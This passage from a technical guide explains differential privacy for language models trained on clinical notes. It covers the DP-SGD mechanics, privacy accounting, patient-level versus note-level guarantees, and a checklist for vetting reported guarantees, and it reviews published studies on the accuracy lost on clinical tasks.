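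7. Keep a record of how each attack worked. Save the agents' searches as well as their final answers, because a model may find a patient and then decline to give the name. Wen and Li found this in 37% of the answers that withheld a name after they had told the agents to protect privacy. The searches can also show which details gave the patient away. The hospital can then remove or generalise similar details throughout the collection and repeat the test on patients whom the attackers haven't seen.

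## Training a model with differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits what a model trained on the cleaned notes can reveal about any one record. An intrusion test doesn't cover this risk because it examines the notes, not the model. Unlike de-identification, DP provides a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the attacker already knows.

### The definition

Imagine training a model on a dataset *D* that includes Ruth Calloway's note, and again on *D′*, which is the same except that her note is missing. Training involves chance, so each dataset can lead to many possible models, some likelier than others. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible models,

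$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing Ruth's note can make any outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and 403 for ε = 6. For example, if training without her note has a 1% chance of producing a model that answers "depression" when someone types Ruth's name, training with it has at most a 7.4% chance when ε = 2, ignoring δ.

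The allowance δ covers rare cases in which the ε limit fails. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, gives the extreme example of a procedure that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's record. This procedure can satisfy the definition of differential privacy if δ is larger than 1/*n*, so a developer needs a δ well below 1/*n*.

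The guarantee also holds whatever people do with the model after training, a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls post-processing invariance. Users can query the finished model any number of times without weakening the guarantee, as long as nobody uses the original patient notes again.

### One training step

Most developers use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to adjust the model to reduce its errors. DP-SGD also limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise. Here is one step for a toy model with two parameters, a clipping length *C* of 1 and a noise multiplier σ of 1.

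1. Sample a batch. Every note has the same small chance of selection. Suppose the software expects to draw three notes and draws exactly three, including Ruth's.

2. Compute a separate gradient for each note and clip it. If a gradient is longer than *C*, the software shrinks it to length *C* and keeps its direction.

| Note | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
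| Second | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Third | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | (−0.6, 0.2) |

3. Add the clipped gradients, which gives (0.3, 0.6).

4. Add noise. For each number, the software draws a random value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ × *C*, which is 1 here. If it draws −0.5 and 0.7, the sum becomes (−0.2, 1.3).

5. Average by dividing by the expected batch size of three, which gives about (−0.07, 0.43).

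6. Update the model by moving each parameter a small distance in the opposite direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by about +0.007 and −0.043.

Without clipping, the sum would have been (2.7, 3.8), and nearly all of it would have come from Ruth's note. Clipping reduces her note's contribution to a length of 1, which is no more than the noise typically adds. Someone who saw only the noisy sum could not be confident that her note was in the batch.

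The noise also did damage by reversing the sign of the first number. This is a problem with small batches. In a batch of 1,000 notes whose gradients mostly point in similar directions, the sum of the gradients is hundreds of times longer, while the noise stays the same size.

### Adding up the privacy spent

Each training step reveals a little about the notes used in it, and training takes hundreds or thousands of steps. The simplest way to calculate the total privacy loss is to add the ε values, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 1. For DP-SGD, this sum is too large to be useful. Developers instead use an accountant, software that tracks how much evidence an observer could gather about one record over the whole run. The noise makes a patient's note look present in some steps and absent in others, so the evidence partly cancels, and the total grows roughly with the square root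 of the number of steps.

Sampling reduces it further. Ruth's note is missing from most batches, and the observer doesn't know which ones include it.

The method used to calculate total privacy loss can greatly change ε. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 9.4, using about a third of the 50,000 images at each step. Without sampling, each step would have an ε of about 0.37, and adding these values would give a total of more than 700. Accounting for how privacy losses partly cancel across steps reduces the total to about 31, for δ = 10⁻⁵. Including the effect of sampling as well gives the published figure of ε = 8.

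### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker examines a trained model to guess whose records were in its training data, and wrongly identifies 1% of the people whose records were not. Differential privacy limits the share of people in the training data that the same attacker can correctly identify.

Without Ruth's note, training has a 1% probability of producing a model that would lead the attacker to accuse her. With her note, the probability is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.01 + \delta$. This bound is about 7.4% for ε = 2 and 54.6% for ε = 4.

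For ε = 6, the formula gives a limit above 400%, which doesn't constrain the attacker, so we need a second limit. When Ruth's note is absent, the attacker correctly concludes that it is absent 99% of the time. By the definition of differential privacy, the attacker must still reach that conclusion at least $(0.99 - \delta)/e^{\varepsilon}$ of the time when her note is present. For ε = 6 that is about 0.25%, so the attacker can identify at most 99.8% of members.

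These caps are loose for DP-SGD. Many different procedures satisfy the same ε and δ, and the cap has to allow for the worst of them. Gomez and colleagues recommend describing DP-SGD by a single number, μ, from a variant called Gaussian differential privacy. It treats the attacker's task as deciding which of two bell curves a value came from, when their centres are μ standard deviations apart. With 1% false accusations, the detection rate is at most

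$$\Phi(\mu - 2.33)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. The table uses their conversion from ε to μ for δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | μ | Cap from ε and δ alone | Cap for DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 54.6% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 1.31 | 99.8% | 15% |

Gomez and colleagues report that the fit is very close for runs of at least 400 steps with a noise multiplier of at least 2. For other runs, the developer should use the privacy accountant to compute the cap directly.

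Measured attacks usually do much worse than even the lower caps allow, because the guarantee has to hold against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, sees every noisy update and may have chosen the other records to make Ruth's stand out. A real attacker usually sees only the finished model's answers.

In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models to assign diagnosis codes to MIMIC discharge summaries and then attacked them. The attack's AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing, at ε = 2, 4 and 6. They suggest that the presence of noise matters more than the exact ε. But the AUROC was only 0.57 on a model trained without noise, so the attack was probably too weak to show a difference between ε = 2 and ε = 6.

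*Beyond the Worst Case* (Swanberg, 2025) found that the absolute risk also depends heavily on the attacker's chance of success beforehand. If δ is negligible, a model trained with ε = 2 can multiply the attacker's odds by at most 7.4. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that Ruth's note was in the training data could become 7% sure, and someone who started at 50% could become 88% sure.

The value of μ also limits how much a model can help someone infer what a record contains. If someone could guess Ruth's diagnosis correctly 25% of the time without the model, access to a model with μ = 0.5 could raise that to at most 43%.

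Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values up to 20, but experiments have shown that the higher values don't always give meaningful privacy.

### One note or one patient

All these figures depend on the unit of privacy, which is whatever the developer adds or removes when comparing the two datasets. In standard DP-SGD it is one training example, because the software clips each example's gradient separately. In Dufour and Duncan's direct training, each example was one discharge summary. If a patient has several summaries in the training data, each has its own limit, so the patient's total influence can be several times the limit for one summary.

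The privacy unit can even be smaller than a note. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) points out that VaultGemma, a Google model pretrained with DP, uses a unit of 1,024 tokens, which its developers created by splitting and merging documents. A long discharge summary could span several units.

Suppose the guarantee covers one note with ε = 2 and Ruth has three. Removing the first changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^2$. Removing the second and third does the same again, for a total of $e^6$. Ruth as a patient therefore has ε = 6. More generally, a patient with *k* notes has a guarantee of

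$$(k\varepsilon,\; k e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\delta)$$

With three notes, δ grows about 164-fold, from 10⁻⁵ to 0.0016. Under the simple caps above, an attacker's highest possible detection rate rises from 7% to 99.8%. The increase is smaller on the μ scale, where μ triples to 1.5 and the cap rises from 3.4% to 20%.

But patients in the family-medicine dataset have 14 notes on average, and for a patient with that many, μ is 7 and the cap is almost 100%. A developer who advertises ε = 2 for that dataset, without saying that it applies to a single note, therefore guarantees the average patient very little privacy.

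### Protecting whole patients

A developer can protect whole patients in three ways. The simplest is to keep only one record from each patient and train as usual. Another is to keep up to *k* records from each patient and add enough noise to cover a group of that size. The third is to sample patients instead of records at each training step, add up the gradients from all of a sampled patient's records, and clip the total to length *C*. The same limit then applies to each patient's contribution to a step, however many records the patient has.

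Järv, Pahikkala and Airola (2026), in *Patient Privacy in Differentially Private Diagnostic Models*, compared the three approaches on two medical datasets. One had 21,799 heart recordings from 18,869 patients, most of whom had a single recording. The other had 33,126 images of skin lesions from 2,056 patients, or about 16 each. Every model had a patient-level guarantee of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The table gives the noise multiplier each approach needed and the resulting AUROC.

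| Approach | Heart: noise | Heart: AUROC | Skin: noise | Skin: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record per patient | 1.77 | 0.90 | 2.53 | 0.61 |
| Up to 3 records | 4.37 | 0.79 | 4.10 | 0.67 |
| Up to 7 records | not tested | not tested | 5.57 | 0.65 |
| All records, clipped per patient | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

For the heart recordings, keeping one per patient worked as well as clipping per patient, because it discarded little data. Allowing up to three per patient was worse, because it added only 14% more data but required enough noise to protect every patient as though they had three recordings.

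Keeping only one skin image per patient discarded 94% of the data and gave the worst result. Clipping per patient had the best median score, although its confidence interval overlaps the three-record version's. It also needed the least noise, largely because each step sampled about 1,024 images, which was 3% of the full dataset but half of the one-per-patient dataset.

Per-patient clipping ran about three times slower than the standard software, partly because that software is better optimised. On the skin data, training took four hours instead of ten minutes, mostly because there were 16 times as many images. All three approaches also reduced accuracy. The same heart model scored 0.98 without DP.

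Järv and colleagues did not run tests on text, but the number of records per patient should matter in the same way. MIMIC-IV has about 2.3 discharge summaries per patient, so keeping one per patient would discard more than half of them. Doing the same with the family-medicine notes would discard about 93%. Clipping per patient is probably better for most collections of notes.

### Relatives and copied text

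Even a patient-level guarantee relies on all of a patient's information being in that patient's own file, which is often not the case with text. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, describes choosing a unit of privacy for text as hard, and Near and Darais give the example of an email in which one person writes about another.

Suppose Ruth's daughter is treated at the same hospital and her note reads "mother has depression, father died in the ferry accident". The software counts this sentence as part of the daughter's record. To remove everything about Ruth, the developer would have to remove both her record and her daughter's, so a guarantee of ε = 2 becomes ε = 4 for her. If four other relatives' notes also mention her, the guarantee for her becomes ε = 12.

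A hospital could treat each family as one unit, but it often doesn't know who is related, and clipping larger groups together loses more information. Removing relatives' details during cleaning is more practical. De-identification software already looks for relatives' names, and the hospital could extend the search to distinctive events such as the ferry accident.

Copied text causes a similar problem. If clinicians paste the line about Ruth's depression into all 14 of her notes, a note-level guarantee limits the influence of each copy separately, and the model can learn from all of them. Clipping per patient solves this if the copies stay in her own file, but it doesn't help when a clinician copies text into another person's record, such as from a mother's chart into her newborn's. The developer can search for passages that appear in several patients' files and delete the extra copies, although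 a search for exact matches will miss reworded ones.

### Practical choices

Batch size is usually the first setting to decide. The noise in the averaged gradient is inversely proportional to batch size, so with σ and *C* both at 1, it falls from 0.33 per parameter for three notes to 0.001 for 1,000. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reports that DP-SGD needs very large batches to produce useful language models. A larger batch also means each patient appears more often, so σ must be higher to give the same privacy guarantee, but the larger batch is usually still worth using. If the batch doesn't fit in memory, the software can process it in pieces, clip each gradient, and add the noise once at the end.

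The clipping length, *C*, does not affect ε, because the noise grows in proportion to it, but it does affect what the model learns. If *C* is too long, the software adds more noise than necessary, and if it is too short, unusual notes lose most of their influence. Dufour and Duncan used 1.0 for a model with one billion parameters and 0.7 for one with three billion, while Järv and colleagues used 10 for their image and heart models, so developers can't simply copy a value from another project. Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* that training with a fixed *C* gets close to the best solution without necessarily reaching it, and that developers can balance the remaining distance against the noise.

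A developer must also decide which parameters to train. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Dufour and Duncan's one-billion-parameter model had about 530,000 of these. Since DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, LoRA reduces the total noise.

LoRA's benefit to accuracy can be small. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full training, using standard DP-SGD at ε = 2. Full training classified 94.1% of news articles correctly and LoRA 93.1%, while LoRA did slightly better at summarising legislation. LoRA's lower memory use is therefore the stronger reason to choose it. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports further gains from choosing which layers of the model receive noisy updates. Training with LoRA but without noise gives no DP guarantee, however few parameters are trained.

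Starting from a public pretrained model helps far more. Gomez and colleagues reproduce image results in which a classifier trained from scratch with ε = 1 was right 57% of the time, and one that started from a model pretrained on public images was right 95% of the time. A pretrained language model has the same advantage because it has already learned English and needs to learn only the clinical part from the noisy updates. The guarantee covers only the hospital's notes, so DP fine-tuning would not remove anything the public model might have learned about Ruth from a newspaper archive.

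The developer should set δ well below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients rather than notes. With 100,000 patients, 1/*n* is 10⁻⁵, so the common default of 10⁻⁵ is too large and 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ is safer. Gomez and colleagues show that ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ can be a stronger guarantee than ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵, so comparing ε values makes sense only when δ is the same.

Developers usually try several settings, and every trial on the real notes adds to the privacy loss. Ten trials at ε = 2 total ε = 20 by simple addition, or about 7.5 with Gaussian accounting at δ = 10⁻⁵. Järv and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from their own tuning, and they call this omission common in research papers but unsuitable for real applications. A hospital can avoid most of this loss by choosing its settings on public or artificial notes and then training once on its own notes.

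### Memory and randomised clipping

DP-SGD requires the length of each note's gradient, while ordinary training requires only the sum of the gradients in a batch. The simplest way to get these lengths is to store every gradient in the batch. For a model with one billion parameters, a single gradient takes about 2 GB at two bytes per number, so a batch of 16 notes would take about 32 GB.

Existing software computes the length of each note's gradient without storing the whole gradient, then scales down the note's contribution before computing the sum. This works well for short texts, but for long ones the extra memory grows with the square of the text length or of the model's width, whichever is smaller.

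Ullah and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, reduce memory use by estimating each gradient's length instead. Their method, randomised clipping, multiplies the gradient's components by a small set of random numbers and measures the length of the much smaller result. If an estimate is too low, the software clips too little and a note has more influence than it should. The privacy accountant allows for the worst pattern of such errors by raising the noise. At ε = 0.7, this increased the noise multiplier from 4.07 to 4.35.

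They tested the method on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with texts of 4,096 tokens. It cut each layer's peak memory by 15 to 40%, and accuracy at ε = 2 and ε = 9 was about the same as with standard DP-SGD. The method helps most when the number of tokens in the text exceeds the model's width, so it could let a hospital train on entire discharge summaries, though none of the tests used clinical notes. Dufour and Duncan truncated their summaries at 512 tokens.

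### Checking a reported guarantee

A statement such as "trained with differential privacy, ε = 2" leaves out most of what a hospital or regulator needs to know. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *We Need a Standard* that real deployments often don't fully disclose their privacy guarantees. NIST warns about vendors who promise that their software makes re-identification impossible.

NIST's guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, are a good basis for checking such claims. The 2023 draft by Near and Darais lists common mistakes, or "privacy hazards", and Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version. The list below applies the draft's hazards to clinical notes and adds some problems specific to DP-SGD.

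- The developer doesn't state the unit of privacy. Ask whether it is a block of text, a note, a hospital stay or a patient, and how many units the patient with the most notes has.
- The developer reports the target ε instead of the achieved one. DP software typically takes a target and a planned number of steps and calculates the noise required. If training then runs longer than planned, the real ε is higher. Ask for the accountant's result after the last step, with the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps, so that someone else can check it.
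- The total leaves out tuning runs. Ask how many models the developer trained on the real notes, including any that failed.
- δ is missing, or is not well below one divided by the number of patients.
- The software did not sample the way the accountant assumed. Many accountants assume that every record has an independent chance of entering each batch, but ordinary training software shuffles the records and works through them in order.
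- The developer has released something else from the same notes. A second model trained with DP adds to the total. A table or model released without DP has no such protection, and the guarantee on the first model does nothing to change that.
- The developer wrote the DP code from scratch. Near and Darais strongly recommend well-tested libraries, because small errors can invalidate the guarantee without any visible sign. This is also a reason for caution with new methods such as randomised clipping.
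- The original notes are poorly secured. If someone steals them, the model's guarantee is irrelevant.

A hospital can also compare a developer's settings with those of other projects. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) describes a public registry with over 30 entries, which NIST has proposed to host. A developer who wants to use a much larger ε than those common in the registry should have to explain why, although a common ε is not necessarily safe.

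## How much accuracy differential privacy costs on clinical tasks

A hospital that chooses a privacy budget is also deciding how much accuracy to give up. On hospital notes, the loss so far has been large. In the most direct comparison, the best private model scored 37% lower than an ordinary one, although part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers trained the models rather than from differential privacy (DP) itself.

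### One classifier, four training routes

Dufour and Duncan trained models to read a discharge summary and assign diagnosis codes, which hospitals use for billing. Ruth Calloway's summary, for example, would get a code for heart failure. The training data were 44,778 summaries from MIMIC-III, and the models could assign only the 50 most common codes. Each summary had 4.5 of these codes on average.

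The researchers trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama model as a classifier in four ways. The first was ordinary LoRA fine-tuning without DP. The second, direct training, applied DP-SGD to the real notes. For the third, they trained a larger model with DP to generate synthetic notes, then trained the classifier on those notes. The fourth, distillation, trained the classifier on the answers of larger private models.

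The table gives the micro-F1, which pools every decision about every code, so common codes count most.

| Training route | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |
| Direct DP-SGD | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |

Without DP, the classifier scored 0.521. Dufour and Duncan report that the best private result, 0.330, recovered 63% of that performance, a loss of 37%. Direct training lost 42% at ε = 6 and half at ε = 2, and training on synthetic notes lost 57% at ε = 6.

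A classifier that ignored the note and gave every patient the seven most common codes would have a micro-F1 of about 0.29, based on code frequencies in the training data. Of the private methods, only distillation and direct training at ε = 6 beat that. The private models still learned something, since distillation at ε = 6 scored 0.303 on macro-F1, which counts all 50 codes equally, while the classifier that ignored the note would score about 0.05.

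### Distillation from private teachers

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of larger ones (the teachers). Dufour and Duncan used DP-SGD to train two three-billion-parameter teachers on the real notes, one to write artificial discharge summaries and the other to assign codes. The second teacher then scored every code for each artificial summary. For a patient with swollen ankles, it might rate heart failure as likely and kidney failure as possible. The student learned to reproduce these scores, which carry more information than a list of codes. Because the student was never trained on real notes, the teachers' privacy guarantee covers it too.

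However, the teachers have to share the privacy budget, so each gets only ε = 1 when the total is ε = 2. The coding teacher scored 0.218 and its student 0.217, while direct training used the whole budget on one model and scored 0.258. Dufour and Duncan split the budget by simple addition. Tighter Gaussian accounting would have allowed each teacher an ε of about 1.4 for the same total, so distillation might have done somewhat better at ε = 2.

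At ε = 6, the coding teacher scored 0.321 and the student 0.330. Dufour and Duncan conclude that a hospital would gain no accuracy by using the larger teacher. But the teacher, trained with half the privacy budget, still beat the small classifier trained directly with all of it (0.304). A three-billion-parameter classifier trained directly at ε = 6 might beat both, but they did not test one. It would also be simpler to produce. Distillation took 38 to 49 hours on one graphics card, while training the small model directly took 5 to 10 hours.

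### How far to trust the 37% figure

The classifiers processed only 512 tokens of each summary, about 17% of the average length, so even the classifier without DP performed poorly. It made about five wrong decisions per summary across the 50 codes, compared with 4.5 for a program that assigned no codes.

The private models also used a simpler optimiser than the ordinary model's AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Batches were limited to what one graphics card could hold, although DP-SGD usually needs much larger ones. Both choices probably made the accuracy loss from DP look larger than it has to be. Each classifier had only about 530,000 trainable parameters, which may limit how much it can learn about 50 diagnoses. Dufour and Duncan ran each setting once, so the 0.01 difference between distillation and direct training at ε = 4 could easily be chance.

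Other features of the study make the loss of accuracy look too small. The guarantee appears to cover one note, not one patient. The training notes came from 39,540 hospital stays, and a patient can have several stays. For someone with three notes, ε = 6 becomes ε = 18. The study's δ of 10⁻⁵ is nearly half of 1/n, where n is the number of notes, but it should be far smaller than 1/n. Protecting whole patients would take more noise or fewer notes, and either would probably reduce accuracy further.

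Dufour and Duncan's membership inference attack had an AUROC between 0.485 and 0.512 on all nine private models, but it barely worked on the ordinary model either (see the previous section). We therefore can't use it to measure how much privacy the private models gained in exchange for their lower accuracy.

### A chatbot trained on medical conversations

Losses look much smaller in *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026), but its training data were conversations between patients and doctors, not hospital records. Bhujel fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 175,000 examples from these conversations. The table compares the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. ROUGE-L measures how much the wording of an answer overlaps with the doctor's. PubMedQA is a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research.

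| Model | Perplexity | ROUGE-L | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 37.3 | 0.133 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 20.0 | 0.163 | 64.2% |
| DP, ε = 1 | 25.3 | 0.149 | 55.4% |
| DP, ε = 3 | 24.8 | 0.152 | 53.4% |
| DP, ε = 5 | 25.0 | 0.149 | 54.4% |
| DP, ε = 7 | 24.3 | 0.154 | 55.0% |

The private models learned to write more like the doctors but did not get better at answering the research questions. Before fine-tuning, the model answered yes to nearly everything, so it was right on every question whose answer was yes but on only 0.6% of those whose answer was no. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the "no" questions to 53%, while the private models reached only 5 to 12%. DP more likely kept fine-tuning from removing the bias towards yes than caused it, since the model had the bias before fine-tuning. Bhujel instead calls the bias a known side effect of DP noise.

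Raising ε from 1 to 7 in this experiment lowered the noise multiplier only from 0.56 to 0.38, and clipping stayed the same. Weaker privacy should raise scores because it requires less noise, so the small change in noise may explain why the scores did not clearly rise with ε. The accounting figures also imply that each training step used about four examples, so the noise was large compared with the signal at every setting. Differences of 0.005 in ROUGE-L are small enough to be chance.

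Private models may also stay close to their starting point, which would tend to give them similar scores. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, models fine-tuned at ε = 8 and ε = 16 remained close to the original model while still learning from the new text, and the model fine-tuned without DP moved much further.

Bhujel's finished chatbot went through two more training stages, which taught it to prefer doctors' answers to those of a model imitating a non-expert. Each of the three stages used the full ε, although the paper explains that the ε values add up across stages. By simple addition, the chatbot labelled ε = 7 has an ε of 21. A panel of three language models rated this chatbot above the ordinary fine-tuned model, 2.86 to 2.40. The ordinary model had not been through the extra stages, so this comparison can't show that DP is harmless. Bhujel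 also trained a non-private chatbot through all the stages, but the panel did not rate it.

### Separating the cost of privacy from the cost of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a model even without DP. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small general model, on synthetic clinical notes and then gave it four multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without DP | Fine-tuned with DP |
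|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 42.2% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Clinical knowledge | 57.4% | 26.8% | 21.5% |
| College biology | 61.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| PubMedQA | 65.8% | 55.8% | 46.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 31 of the 36 points lost in clinical knowledge between the first and last columns, and DP accounts for the other 5. On PubMedQA, each accounts for about half of the loss. Comparing only those two columns would therefore overstate the effect of DP.

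The first three tests may understate the harm from DP. Guessing scores 25% on their four-option questions, and ordinary fine-tuning had already brought the model close to that, which left little accuracy for DP to remove. Jawad and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an older model, and got the opposite result on PubMedQA. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed its score (48.2% to 48.0%), but with DP it fell to 32.4%. The private models in these tests had ε = 100, which gives almost no formal protection, and the researchers call this setting preliminary.

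In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 15,000 augmented clinical notes with much stricter privacy budgets. On notes outside the training data, perplexity was 52.3 before fine-tuning and 11.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. With DP, it was 26.7 at ε = 6.37 and rose steadily to 33.2 at ε = 0.22. The private models learned from the notes, but much less than the ordinary one.

This experiment is also better evidence than Dufour and Duncan's that DP protects patients, because the attack worked on the unprotected model. The attack's AUROC was 0.82 without DP and between 0.50 and 0.51 at all four privacy budgets.

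A fair test therefore compares the private model with both the starting model and a good non-private model trained in the same way. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that private models had about 150% of the non-private baseline's utility and concludes that DP can improve privacy and usefulness together. However, the baseline had overfitted to 300 short sentences from patient records. Its perplexity on general text was 180, compared with about 120 for the private models. Stopping the baseline's training earlier would probably have removed most of the private models' advantage.

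### Results in other areas of medicine

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat et al., 2026) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. Many models kept most of their accuracy at an ε of around 10 but lost much more at around 1. The examples below come from this review.

| Task and measure | No DP | Larger ε | Smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | 0.90 | 0.87 (ε = 7.9) | 0.84 (ε = 0.5) |
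| Abdominal CT scans, AUROC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.92 (ε = 0.5) |
| Speech disorders, accuracy | 99% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88% (ε = 0.9) |
| Skin photographs, accuracy | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

The reviewers attribute the larger losses mainly to small datasets and more varied inputs. Pretraining helped consistently, and in one study the private models learned nothing useful without it. Models trained at ε = 10 often keep their accuracy on scans, but very few of the studies used clinical text, so the same may not hold for notes. Assigning 50 diagnoses from varied prose is probably harder to learn from noisy updates than recognising a few findings on an X-ray.

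Researchers often cite a loss of 40% or more for clinical text. That figure comes from *Can large language models be privacy preserving and fair medical coders?* (Dadsetan, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024), which also used the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes. Progress since this early result has been modest. Dufour and Duncan's direct training did no better a year later, and distillation reduced the loss only to 37%.

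In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to adjust the clipping and noise during training. Performance on later tasks rose by a similarly small amount, 5.6% on average.

The language models in these clinical tests had at most eight billion parameters. Much stronger models now exist, and a model that starts with more medical knowledge has less to learn from the notes. The accuracy loss could therefore be smaller today, but a hospital would have to measure it on its own task.

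### Rare conditions and small groups

Average accuracy can hide larger losses for patients with rare conditions. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 notes, of which 270 describe heart failure and one describes a rare muscle disease. DP-SGD clips each note's gradient to a maximum length of 1. If the heart failure gradients all point the same way, together they can move the model by up to 270 units. The rare disease note can move it by at most 1 unit, which is about the size of the noise that DP-SGD adds.

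Clipping also tends to shrink a rare note's gradient more, because the model predicts unfamiliar text badly and the gradient is probably large. Over many training steps, the noise partly averages out and a weak signal can still build up, but the privacy budget limits the number of steps.

Better methods can't entirely remove the loss of accuracy on rare diseases. If only one patient in the data has a disease, learning about the disease from the data means learning about that patient, which a patient-level guarantee limits. A group of *k* patients has a guarantee of *k*ε, so the limit loosens as the group grows, and a model can learn far more from 300 patients with a disease than from three.

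*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) also shows mathematically, for a simple kind of model, that privacy adds less error for a group as its share of the data grows. The error also depends on differences in clipping and in how distinctive each group's features are. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) traces much of the harm to "inequitable clipping", in which some groups lose more of their gradients than others, and warns that the imbalance in health records makes this more serious.

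*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), however, describes a 2023 finding that accuracy losses are unequal across groups mainly when developers reuse settings that suit non-private training. Tuning the private model separately might therefore avoid much of the harm. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study of X-rays and CT scans in which the loss was unrelated to the size of the patient group. Accuracy fell most for difficult and rare conditions, and some underrepresented groups even did better with stronger privacy.

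Few studies of clinical notes have measured whether differential privacy affects some patient groups more than others. Dadsetan and colleagues found that the gap in recall between male and female patients was over 3% larger in their private models than in their non-private ones. Only five of the 74 studies in the review checked for differences between patient groups, and three of those did so at several privacy levels. In one study of speech disorders, some age groups lost more accuracy than others.

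Dufour and Duncan reported scores for individual diagnoses but did not compare patient groups. The table compares four of these scores with the F1 of a program that assigns the diagnosis to every patient.

| Diagnosis | Training notes | Assigned to everyone | No DP | Distillation, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 11,011 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Acute kidney failure | 7,936 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
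| High blood fats | 7,429 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Urinary tract infection | 6,049 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The private model was still useful for coronary artery disease, but for urinary tract infections it was only slightly better than assigning the code to everyone. The size of the loss does not follow how common the diagnosis is. Across all 50 codes, distillation reduced macro-F1 by 39% and micro-F1 by 37%, so the less common codes lost only slightly more accuracy. But even the tenth most common code appears in 5,422 training notes, so a hospital can't use these results to predict how accurate a private model would be for a disease with 20 patients.

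### Testing accuracy before deployment

The following test would show a hospital whether a private model is good enough for its own patients.

1. Set the clinical threshold first. Clinicians should decide what the model has to achieve before anyone sees a result. For readmission, they might require it to find 80% of the patients who return within 30 days while flagging no more than a quarter of all patients. "90% of the non-private score" is a poor threshold because the non-private model may be inadequate too. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* treats the choice of privacy budget as a policy decision, which measurements of accuracy and attack risk can inform. The people who set the threshold should therefore also help choose ε.

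2. Divide the data by patient. All of Ruth's notes should go into either the training set or the test set. Dufour and Duncan divided theirs by hospital stay, so one patient's notes could end up in both.

3. Build the baselines. Test a program that always gives the commonest answers, the starting model without fine-tuning, and a non-private model trained on the same notes. Give the private and non-private models the same text length and the same number of trainable parameters, but tune each separately. The non-private model has no privacy guarantee, so it should stay inside the hospital, and staff should delete it after the test.

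4. Compare several budgets, for example patient-level ε of 1, 3 and 8 with the same δ. Rehearse on public notes such as MIMIC to limit the privacy loss from tuning. If accuracy hardly changes between budgets, use the smallest ε.

5. Repeat the training. Run each final setting at least five times with different random seeds and report the range as well as the average. If one method's scores run from 0.28 to 0.33, a lead of 0.01 over another method means little. Decide in advance which run to release, since choosing the best one adds to the privacy loss.

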